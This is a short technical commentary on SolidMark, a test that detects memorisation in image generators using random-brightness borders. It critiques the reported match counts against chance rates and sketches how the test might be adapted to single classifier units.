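SolidMark tests whether a generator has memorised a particular image, and it doesn't require retraining the model for each image tested. Kriplani and colleagues put a grey border of random brightness around every training image. After training, they give the generator an image without its border and have it fill in the border. The brightness is unrelated to the picture, so a generator that reproduces it much more often than chance must have memorised which brightness went with which picture.

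The number of matches therefore has to be compared with the number expected by chance. If the brightness is a random number from 0 to 1, a guess will be within 0.1 of it about 19–20% of the time, or for roughly 950 to 1,000 of 5,000 images. In a test on 5,000 face photographs, Kriplani and colleagues found 924 matches within 0.1 and 37 within 0.005, where guessing would give about 50. They report these as memorised images, but guessing would produce at least as many.

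The researchers also used SolidMark to re-examine four methods for reducing memorisation. An earlier study had found that these methods lowered a measure based on SSCD similarity by 4–16%, but the number of SolidMark matches hardly changed. Kriplani and colleagues suggest this is because the methods alter the text prompt, while SolidMark's border test depends mainly on the picture. Alternatively, many of the matches may have occurred by chance, and no method could reduce those.

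The test produces some matches by chance, can miss weak memorisation and may struggle with heavily duplicated images. In one experiment, the share of images with a match within 0.005 rose from 10% for images with two copies to 36% for those with five. But each copy had its own border and a match with any copy counted, so extra copies also gave each guess more chances to match.

A classifier cannot fill in a border, but a version of the test could work for single units. One could train the classifier on images with random borders, then measure a unit's activation for a photograph with the border it had in training and with many others. If the training border consistently gives the highest activation, the unit has probably memorised that combination. A negative result would not show that the feature is general, because a unit can also respond to one particular photograph whatever its border.
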